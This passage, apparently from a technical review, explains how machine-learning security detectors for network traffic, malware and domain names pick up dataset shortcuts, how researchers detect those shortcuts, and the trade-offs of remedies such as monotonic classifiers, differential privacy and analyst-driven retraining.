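Explanations require a trained model, and their quality depends on the model and the tool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, search the data instead. Their method, BiasSeeker, measures how much each packet field reveals about the label. It starts from mutual information, which for a field *X* and a label *Y* is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) ln [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*)P(*y*))]

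where the sum covers every combination of field value and label. The result is 0 if the field and label are independent. But mutual information overrates fields with many values. If every packet has a unique serial number, the number identifies each packet and hence its label, although it would be useless on new packets. BiasSeeker therefore uses adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (*I* − E[*I*]) / (max{*H*(*X*), *H*(*Y*)} − E[*I*])

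*H* measures how unpredictable a variable is, and E[*I*] is the average mutual information after randomly shuffling the labels. The serial number has as much mutual information with the shuffled labels as with the real ones, so *I* equals E[*I*] and its adjusted score is 0. A field that corresponds exactly to the label would score 1.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to 19 public datasets of VPN traffic, malware traffic and encrypted applications. Addresses and ports consistently ranked near the top. A genuine sign of an attack should also reveal the label and rank high, so people who know the protocols must still inspect the top fields to decide which are shortcuts. This is easier than inspecting hundreds of fields.

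Comparing a field under different network conditions can help show whether a detector can rely on it. Wang and colleagues measured how much the distributions of several fields changed between a fast, stable network and a slow, unreliable one carrying the same applications. On a scale where 0 means no change, the TCP window size changed by 2.36 and TCP length by 0.06. The window size therefore depended heavily on the network, and a model that relied on it could fail on a different one.

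The ranking can also completely miss shortcuts that depend on a combination of fields. Wang and colleagues argue that any field a model exploits must share some information with the label and should therefore appear near the top, but some fields are informative only when combined. Suppose each of two yes/no fields is "yes" in half of all attacks and half of all benign flows, but the two always match in attacks and never match in benign flows. Each field alone has an adjusted score of about 0, yet a model that compares them can separate the classes perfectly.

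### Editing a feature, then retraining without it

A targeted edit changes only the feature suspected of being a shortcut, as when Drichel and Meyer added "www." to malicious domain names. If the verdicts change, the detector relies on that feature. Researchers can then remove the feature from the training data and retrain the detector to find out whether it needs the feature.

Arp and colleagues tested two methods that identify programmers from their code, using 1,632 files by 204 entrants in a programming competition. Many entrants paste a personal template into every solution, including functions that the solution never uses. When the researchers deleted unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained the models, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original. The original models had relied heavily on the templates,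 although the remaining code contained enough information for nearly the same accuracy.

Experiments on encrypted traffic gave less uniform results. The first three rows of the table come from Yu and colleagues, who replaced IP addresses with zeros. The last row comes from Cherepanov and colleagues, who hid the ports and the TCP sequence and acknowledgement numbers from a network that never received IP addresses. All scores are macro-F1.

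| Model and dataset | Original | Fields hidden only in the test | Fields hidden in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC, USTC-TFC | 99.4% | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| NetMamba, USTC-TFC | 99.4% | 86.4% | 99.4% |
| ET-BERT, CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | 82.4% | 4.3% | 35.3% |
| Convolutional network, ISCX VPN-nonVPN | 93.7% | 45.9% | 91.2% |

YaTC, NetMamba and the convolutional network regained all or nearly all of their scores after retraining, but ET-BERT did not. Yu and colleagues suggest that the addresses may have contained information it needed, or that packets without addresses were too different from those in its pretraining.

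More than one set of clues can be enough for a model to score highly. In another experiment on ISCX VPN-nonVPN, Cherepanov and colleagues gave a tree-based model only the two port numbers and the TCP sequence number, and it was 93.3% accurate. The convolutional network came close to that accuracy without those fields. Its recovery doesn't show that the remaining information was meaningful, because the network may have found another shortcut.

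Yu and colleagues warn against treating a drop in a test-only experiment as a measure of how much information a field contributes. Part of the drop may occur because the edited input looks unlike anything in training. The test-only result is still the relevant one for an attack, because the attacker edits an input after training and the defender cannot retrain first.

The edit also has to be realistic. A packet with zeros instead of a destination address would never reach its target, so a model's reaction to one is weak evidence about evasion. A better test replaces the field with a value that an attacker could use, confirms that the attack still works, and counts only the attacks that the model detected before the edit but classifies as benign after it. Macro-F1 cannot provide this count, because it also falls when the model misclassifies harmless traffic.

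Removing one field at a time can hide a field's importance. Yu and colleagues ranked the fields in CSTNET-TLS 1.3 twelve times, using four measures of importance and three random seeds. The source address was in the top five in 11 rankings, and removing it lowered the retrained classifier's macro-F1 by 22.4 points. The destination address was in the top five in 8, but removing it had almost no effect.

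On ISCXVPN, a classifier that used only the destination port lost 48 points when the researchers kept each flow entirely in either the training set or the test set. Yet removing the port from a classifier that used all the fields changed its score by only 0.1 points. One likely reason is that fields duplicate each other. If the address and the port both identify the recording, a model can still recognise it after losing one of them, so a test has to remove both to expose the dependence.

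Unlike targeted edits, a test on independently collected data doesn't require someone to suspect a feature first, because two collections are less likely to share the same accidental patterns. Sharma and colleagues trained a model on each of their two datasets and tested it on the other, using the three types of service found in both. Macro-F1 was 0.246 in one direction and 0.286 in the other, no better than a trivial predictor. They ran this test with only one random seed and had to decide which categories in the two datasets corresponded. The test also doesn't show why the models did poorly. They may have learned shortcuts, or the same services may behave differently on the two networks.

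## What reduces these weaknesses, and at what cost?

Engineers can respond to a biased or overfitted detector by changing its features, training data or training method, or the way operators run it. Each remedy has a drawback, usually more missed attacks, more false alarms or more work for staff, and most still leave attackers some way to evade detection.

### Removing features that attackers control

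*False Sense of Security*, the study of machine-generated domain names, measured the drawbacks of removing shortcuts. Drichel and Meyer retrained their neural network on less and less of each name, ending with only the registered part, such as "example" in "www.example.com".

| What the detector receives | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full names, original data | 99.9% | 99.98% | 0.3% |
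| Full names, valid only, one per registered part | 96.9% | 98.1% | 4.2% |
| The same, without endings | 95.4% | 97.9% | 7.1% |
| The same, without prefixes | 93.1% | 93.7% | 7.6% |
| Registered part only | 89.1% | 88.8% | 10.5% |

The second row keeps all the features but drops invalid names and all but one name for each registered part, so the detector can't score well by repeatedly recognising the university's own domain. This change raised the false-positive rate by about 4 points, and removing the prefix and ending raised it by another 6. The last version also missed every name from two malware families, Redyms and Ud3, which the averages don't show.

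Drichel and Meyer then tried the reduced detector on a different network. They trained it on names from the university network and malware up to November 2017, and tested it on about 311 million benign names that Siemens recorded in April 2019. The malicious test names came from 46 algorithms active that month. On average, the detector caught 85.7% of an algorithm's names with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It caught every name from three of the four algorithms that were new since training, but only 15% from the fourth.

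The false-positive rate was a twentieth of the laboratory figure, probably because each benign registered part appeared only once in the laboratory test, while common ones appeared many times on the company's network. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10 rare registered parts out of 100, and the other 90 account for 1,990 of the 2,000 names on the network. Its false-positive rate is 10% when each registered part is counted once, as in the laboratory, and 0.5% when every name on the network is counted. The researchers ran the laboratory detectors on the company's names and got very similar results, so the newer training run doesn't explain the improvement.

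Even a false-positive rate of 0.5% produces many false alarms at this scale. If the network had received all of that month's roughly 1.2 million malicious names, only about 40% of alarms would have been real. A stricter threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise that share to about 70%, but recall would fall to 67%. An operator would need to combine several verdicts from the same computer before acting.

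Removing the prefix and the ending stops attacks that use them, but the detector is probably still biased towards classifying longer names as benign. Cylance's patch had a similar limit because it removed only the features that were easiest to tamper with.

### Broader and more varied data

Engineers can prevent many shortcuts by collecting benign and malicious examples from the same places and periods. The Hypercube dataset contains 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, each dated by its upload. All of them come from Google Play, so a classifier trained on the dataset can't use the app store to tell malicious apps from benign ones.

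Better data collection doesn't stop evasion, however. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) trained detectors on Hypercube and simulated an attacker who grafts pieces of benign apps onto malware. With full knowledge of the model and up to 100 grafts per app, the attacker hid at least 95% of the malware that each existing detector had caught, with two exceptions. For one detector the figure was 64%, and the other was designed to resist additions. Some features are more common in benign apps, so even with a carefully collected dataset, a detector can learn to treat them as signs that an app is benign.

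Removing duplicates stops a large group of near-identical examples from dominating training, although it also makes a test less like ordinary use.

Where collecting more data is too expensive, engineers can create altered copies of what they have, which is called data augmentation. Yan and colleagues designed a method for packet sequences. It treats a list of packet lengths as a combination of slow waves, which describe the overall trend, and fast waves, which describe small local changes. The trend should survive a lost packet or a slightly different version of a program. The method has three steps:

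1. Shift some packets in each sequence and slightly alter others, to imitate changes in network conditions.
2. Pick two flows. If one is malicious and the other benign, blend both their values and their labels. A blend of 70% malicious and 30% benign gets the label 0.7.
3. If both flows have the same label, cut them into short windows. In each window, combine the slow waves of one flow with the fast waves of the other, and keep the label.

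The blending in step 2 is an older technique called Mixup. The table shows F1 with and without the full method. LSTM is a general-purpose neural network for sequences, and TMWF is the traffic classifier that had failed completely on a second laboratory network.

| Model and unfamiliar traffic | Unfamiliar, without | Unfamiliar, with | Familiar, without | Familiar, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, new tunnelling tool and servers | 0.387 | 0.918 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
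| TMWF, new tunnelling tools and browser | 0.832 | 0.906 | 0.996 | 0.978 |
| TMWF, second laboratory network | 0 | 0.496 | 0.805 | 0.622 |
| LSTM, internet backbone a week later | 0.766 | 0.768 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| LSTM, private real network 11 weeks later | 0.750 | 0.762 | 0.901 | 0.909 |

The large gains came on staged traffic, and the LSTM barely improved on the two real networks. Mixup alone produced most of the gain in the first row, with an F1 of 0.904, but it made TMWF worse in the second row.

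Augmentation raised the LSTM's false-positive rate in the first row from 0.06% to 0.45%. On staged traffic, three of the four models examined more closely had slightly lower recall with augmentation when the researchers capped the false-positive rate at between 0.1% and 0.5%, depending on the model. Operators who can tolerate few false alarms might therefore lose detections.

Yan and colleagues did not test the augmentation method against evasion. They removed three known shortcuts from the detector LUCID by hand before the experiments on encrypted lookups, so these results don't show that augmentation would have stopped LUCID from using those shortcuts. The method can't help much with attacks whose overall trend differs from anything in the training data, and it works best on flows of at least six packets.

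### Regularisation and early stopping

Regularisation adds a penalty for complexity to the training loss. A common version penalises large weights:

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) + λ Σ *w*ⱼ²

Here λ controls the strength of the penalty. With early stopping, engineers regularly check the model on a validation set and stop training when its results no longer improve. The penalty and early stopping can both reduce overfitting and make membership inference harder, as Jebreel and Sánchez found with image classifiers.

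Early stopping and regularisation don't specifically discourage a model from using a shortcut that also works on the validation set. Drichel and Meyer used early stopping, but adding "www." still hid 74% of the malicious domain names their detectors had caught. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues trained a malware classifier and two spam filters with lasso, a form of regularisation that sets many weights to zero. An attacker who knew the weights could hide every malicious file by appending at most 41 short byte sequences. Seven words were enough to get every message past one spam filter, and four were enough for the other.

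Engineers can also limit how much weight any single feature carries, so that an attacker has to add more features to evade detection. Fleshman and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a classifier of this kind, Sec-SVM, still caught 60% of Android malware under attack, down from 95%. In Herzog and colleagues' test, the attacker evaded Sec-SVM every time. The tests used different data and attacks, but they suggest that spreading the weight makes evasion harder without reliably preventing it.

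### Learning features that stay stable

If a feature predicts malware in one year but not the next, it may be a shortcut. Some training methods therefore divide the data into groups, such as periods or networks, and favour models that work about equally well in each. One way is to minimise

average loss across groups + β × variance of the loss across groups

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.02 in the first year and 0.12 in the second, while another has 0.10 in both. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average loss is lower, at 0.07. With β set to 20, the first model's variance of 0.0025 adds 0.05 to its total, raising it to 0.12. The second model's total stays at 0.10 because its loss doesn't vary, so training selects it instead.

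Herzog and colleagues tested TIF, a method for finding features that stay stable over time. They trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with monthly retraining. TIF reached an F1 of 39.6%, compared with 37.5% for DeepDrebin, an ordinary neural network using the same features. The gain is small, since each figure varied by about one point between runs.

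TIF gave no protection against benign code grafted into malware, and the attacker evaded both TIF and DeepDrebin every time. When the altered malware also entered the retraining data, TIF's F1 fell to 1.9% and DeepDrebin's to 17.4%. A feature can predict benign apps reliably for years until an attacker starts adding it to malware. Stable-feature training also requires the shortcut to vary across training groups. In the Internet-of-Things dataset whose attacks nearly all came from one machine, that machine's address would look like a stable feature in every recording.

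### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which trains a model on altered attacks, protects mainly against the kinds of alteration that engineers include in the training data. The model can also overfit to those alterations, as Rice and Wong found with images.

The main drawback of making malware detectors more robust is an increase in false alarms. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) cites earlier research in which retraining on altered malware drastically increased the false-positive rate. If many altered attacks closely resemble benign files, a model can catch them only by flagging some of those benign files too. The paper proposes a measure of distance between PDF structures and trains the classifier to resist changes within a small distance, which keeps false positives low. The robustness guarantee does not cover larger changes.

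### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. Let *M* be a randomised training program and *D* and *D*′ two datasets that differ in one record. The program is ε-differentially private if, for every set *O* of possible models,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*)

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Engineers usually limit how far each example can move the model's parameters in a training step, then add random noise. This gives a slightly weaker guarantee that allows a small additional probability, δ.

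The definition directly limits membership inference. If an attack wrongly labels a share *q* of non-members as members, it can correctly identify at most *e*^ε × *q* of the members. Its advantage is therefore at most

*e*^ε × *q* − *q* ≤ *e*^ε − 1

which is the bound that Yeom and colleagues proved. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can identify no more than 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of about 300%, so it guarantees nothing at that false-positive rate.

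The same calculation shows how little a detector can learn from one example of a rare attack. Suppose a detector has a 2% chance of catching a variant of some unusual malware without having seen the original. With ε set to 1, adding one copy of the original to the training data can raise that chance to at most 5.4%.

Differential privacy doesn't remove shortcuts, because it limits the influence of each record separately. A pattern that appears in thousands of records can still have a large effect on the model.

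### Classifiers that ignore benign evidence

A monotonic classifier never lowers its malicious score when someone adds a feature. If *S* is the set of features in a file and *T* is anything an attacker adds, then

*f*(*S* ∪ *T*) ≥ *f*(*S*)

The simplest monotonic classifier is a linear one with no negative weights. It adds up evidence that a file is malicious and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a malicious file scores 6 against a threshold of 5. In an ordinary linear classifier, an attacker can append benign text with a weight of −3, which lowers the score to 3. A monotonic classifier gives that text a weight of zero or more, so the score stays at 6 or rises. The attack that got malware past Cylance's product only added text, so it would fail against a fully monotonic detector.

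Microsoft has described monotonic models similarly and notes that attackers routinely add clean features to malware. The company credits the proposal to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) trained and tested such a classifier on more than a million programs from VirusTotal. It caught 62% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, a drop of about 13% compared with an ordinary classifier.

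Fleshman and colleagues measured the loss for two malware classifiers and two spam filters when nobody was attacking them.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Monotonic accuracy | Ordinary recall | Monotonic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes | 94.1% | 89.4% | 97.2% | 88.8% |
| Linear malware classifier using six-byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 98.7% | 88.5% |
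| Spam filter, 2006 emails | 96.5% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 82.0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 emails | 99.7% | 93.6% | 99.9% | 94.0% |

Attacks that added content stopped working on the linear malware classifier and both spam filters when these were made monotonic. However, the share of malware that the linear classifier missed rose from 1.3% to 11.5%.

The attack's success rate on MalConv fell from 95.4% to 0.6%, and the remaining successes were due to a dataset bias. MalConv fills the unused space after a short file with a special marker. The network had learned to treat this marker as slightly malicious, probably because malicious files in the training data were shorter on average. Appending anything, even random bytes, replaced some markers and lowered the score, which let a few small files escape detection. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the marker to have no effect on the score.

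*Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that later studies found more successful appending attacks on this version of MalConv. It attributes their success to the layer that converts bytes into numbers, which prevents the network as a whole from being monotonic. The guarantee therefore holds only if every step from file to score is monotonic, including feature calculation. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that histograms, a common type of feature, usually fail this requirement. For example, if a feature records the share of each byte value in a file, appending one value lowers the shares of the others.

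Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets to reduce the loss in accuracy. It first converts the text of each feature, such as a permission or a web address, into numbers. This lets it use features that appeared after training, which matters because 85% of the distinct features in the test period were absent from the training year. A neural network then computes 200 values φ₁ to φ₂₀₀ for each feature. MalSets keeps only the highest of each and adds them up with weights that can't be negative:

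*f*(*S*) = *b* + Σ *w*ⱼ max φⱼ(*s*), with every *w*ⱼ ≥ 0

The maximum is over all features *s* in the app, so adding a feature can raise it but never lower it. The table compares the F1 of four ordinary detectors with that of their monotonic versions when there is no attack.

| Detector | Ordinary | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear) | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 38.1% | 23.9% |
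| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets design | 48.1% | 38.4% |

No attack evaded any of the monotonic versions. The monotonic MalSets had an F1 a fifth lower than the ordinary version's, but still slightly outperformed the ordinary DeepDrebin. The comparison covers one dataset, and the attacks were simulated by calculating changes to features.

In a monotonic classifier, adding a feature to an app can never lower its malware score. A benign app that contains every feature of a malicious one must therefore score at least as high, so the classifier can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the benign one. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware when a detector uses a standard list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it uses all available features.

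Attackers can still evade a monotonic classifier by removing malicious features or hiding them by packing the program. Fleshman and colleagues leave packing to other defences, such as running the program and watching what it does. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotonicity to records of a program's behaviour, so that harmless extra activity can't lower the score. Malware that does nothing harmful while being observed could still pass. Monotonic classifiers are also vulnerable to poisoning, since an attacker who corrupts the training data can change which features count as malicious.

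### Retraining with analysts' labels

Regular retraining lets a detector learn new attacks and new kinds of benign files. Analysts can label only a few cases, so many systems send them the ones that the detector classified with the lowest confidence. In Herzog and colleagues' experiment, most detectors received labels each month for their 400 lowest-confidence apps. At the rate of 80 apps a day cited in *TESSERACT*, a company would need five working days a month to label them. Even with these labels, the best detector's F1 score was only 48.1%.

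The researchers also simulated an attacker who altered every malicious app from January 2022 onwards. Analysts labelled some of the altered apps, and the detectors were retrained on them. In one version, the attacker stopped adding code once the detector classified the app as benign. In the other, the attacker continued until the detector was also confident enough in that label that the app would probably not be sent to an analyst.

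| Detector | F1 without attack | F1 when the attacker stops early | F1 when the attacker avoids analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 38.3% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 43.6% | 32.3% | 34.1% |
| MalSets design, ordinary | 48.1% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| MalSets, monotonic | 38.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% |

Adding altered apps to the retraining data helped some detectors far more than others. It cut the attacker's evasion rate from 100% to 26% against DRMD, but left it at 100% against Drebin.

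The last two rows show the trade-off for a buyer. Without an attack, the monotonic version scores 9.7 points lower in F1 than the ordinary version. If every attacker knows the model and stops early, it scores 1.7 points higher, which is less than the ordinary version's variation between runs. If attackers also avoid the analysts, it scores 8.1 points higher. Real attackers probably fall between these extremes, since few have full knowledge of a detector.

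Retraining also takes time to work, so an attack can succeed until analysts label examples of it. Each round of retraining also gives attackers another opportunity to poison the data.

### Rejecting unfamiliar cases

A detector can also decline to give a verdict. Transcend, a method from 2017, measures how unusual a new file is compared with earlier files of the class the detector has assigned it. If *a* is the new file's score for unusualness and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the scores of the earlier files, then

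*p* = (number of *a*ᵢ that are at least *a*) / *n*

If the detector calls a file benign but only 10 of 1,000 earlier benign files were as unusual as this one, *p* is 0.01. An operator who set the limit at 0.05 would send the file to an analyst. Transcend's successor, Transcendent, needs less computation because it compares new files with a separate calibration set.

Rejection works only if the detector's mistakes look unusual or uncertain. Herzog and colleagues scored how well each detector's confidence separated its errors from its correct verdicts (lower is better). DRMD had a higher F1 than DeepDrebin but a worse confidence score, 9.4 compared with 4.4. When the attacker stopped as soon as the detector called an app benign, DRMD's score rose to 17.7. MalSets, which is monotonic, also had a worse score than its ordinary version (6.7 compared with 4.2), so a monotonic design may make rejection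 less effective.

An attacker can try to avoid rejection by making malware look like a typical benign file, much as the simulated attacker avoided the analysts. Rejection works better against new attacks that aren't disguised this way. A low limit lets more of these attacks through, while a high limit leaves analysts with more files than they can check.

### Checking some cases at random

Random checks can help correct for selective labels by revealing mistakes that the detector makes confidently. Each checked case is weighted by 1/*q*, where *q* was its probability of being checked, so that it also represents similar cases that nobody checked.

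In the earlier example, a bank never investigates 500 subscription-like payments, 50 of which are fraudulent. If investigators checked a random 100 of them, they would find about 10 frauds on average. Each payment had a one in five chance of being checked, so each fraud found counts as five, which gives an estimate of 50. The estimate has a standard error of about 13, which is small enough to show that the bank has a serious problem.

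Spreading the checks over all payments would work less well. If the bank checked 1% of the payments its detector had not flagged, it would have only a 40% chance of finding any of the 50 frauds. Dividing payments into types and sampling from each makes a hidden pattern easier to find, but the bank has to choose useful types in advance.

These figures are calculations, not results from a live system. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered random checks unrealistic, but 100 checks a month would use only about 3% of the investigators' capacity in their study. Checking blocked payments would cost more, because the bank would have to let some of them through and accept the losses.

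Malware analysts could do the same with part of a monthly labelling budget. An attacker could then no longer be sure that an app the detector misclassifies with high confidence would escape inspection.

### Adding a different detector

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If one detector misses 10% of attacks, another misses 20%, and their errors are independent, together they miss 2%. If the second misses everything the first does, together they still miss 10%. Two models trained on the same biased data may be close to this worse case.

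Drichel and Meyer propose running the reduced domain-name detector alongside the original. If only the reduced detector raises an alarm, an attacker may have added a misleading prefix or ending. If only the original does, the name may come from a family that the reduced detector can't recognise. But counting alarms from either detector gives a false-positive rate at least as high as that of the worse one. An attacker might also evade both by adding "www." to names from an algorithm like Redyms, whose names the reduced detector missed entirely.

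Fleshman and colleagues suggest a different pairing, using an ordinary model in normal operation and switching to a monotonic one when there are signs of an attack. This would avoid the monotonic model's lower recall most of the time, but it depends on noticing the attack.

After the Cylance bypass, the CERT Coordination Center advised developers to keep using signatures and hand-written rules alongside machine learning, and advised operators to add checks at the network or mail server. These methods have their own weaknesses, but text appended to fool a neural network may not affect a signature that matches the original code.

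### Choosing a remedy for each fault

Engineers need to know which fault a detector has before they choose a remedy. If it treats "www." as a sign that a name is safe, differential privacy won't correct that. Removing the prefix will, but it won't hide which names were in the training data.

| Fault | Most suitable remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The detector relies on a few features that attackers can easily change | Remove them and retrain | Lower accuracy, and possibly other shortcuts |
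| Added benign content can outweigh malicious evidence | A monotonic classifier | Packing and removal of malicious features |
| The data comes from a few sources or narrow conditions | Matched collection, then augmentation | Attacks unlike anything collected |
| The model memorises individual records | Regularisation, or differential privacy if a guarantee is necessary | Shortcuts, and weaker detection of rare attacks |
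| Attacks and benign cases have changed since training | Retraining, with rejection of unfamiliar cases | Attacks that succeed before analysts label them |
| The detector determines which cases get reliable labels | Random checks of unflagged cases | Patterns too rare for the sample to find |

Some of these remedies conflict. Frequent retraining can make membership inference easier, and stronger privacy protection can weaken the detection of rare attacks. A company that trains on public malware may reasonably give up some privacy for better detection, but a bank that trains on customers' payments has more to lose from a leak.
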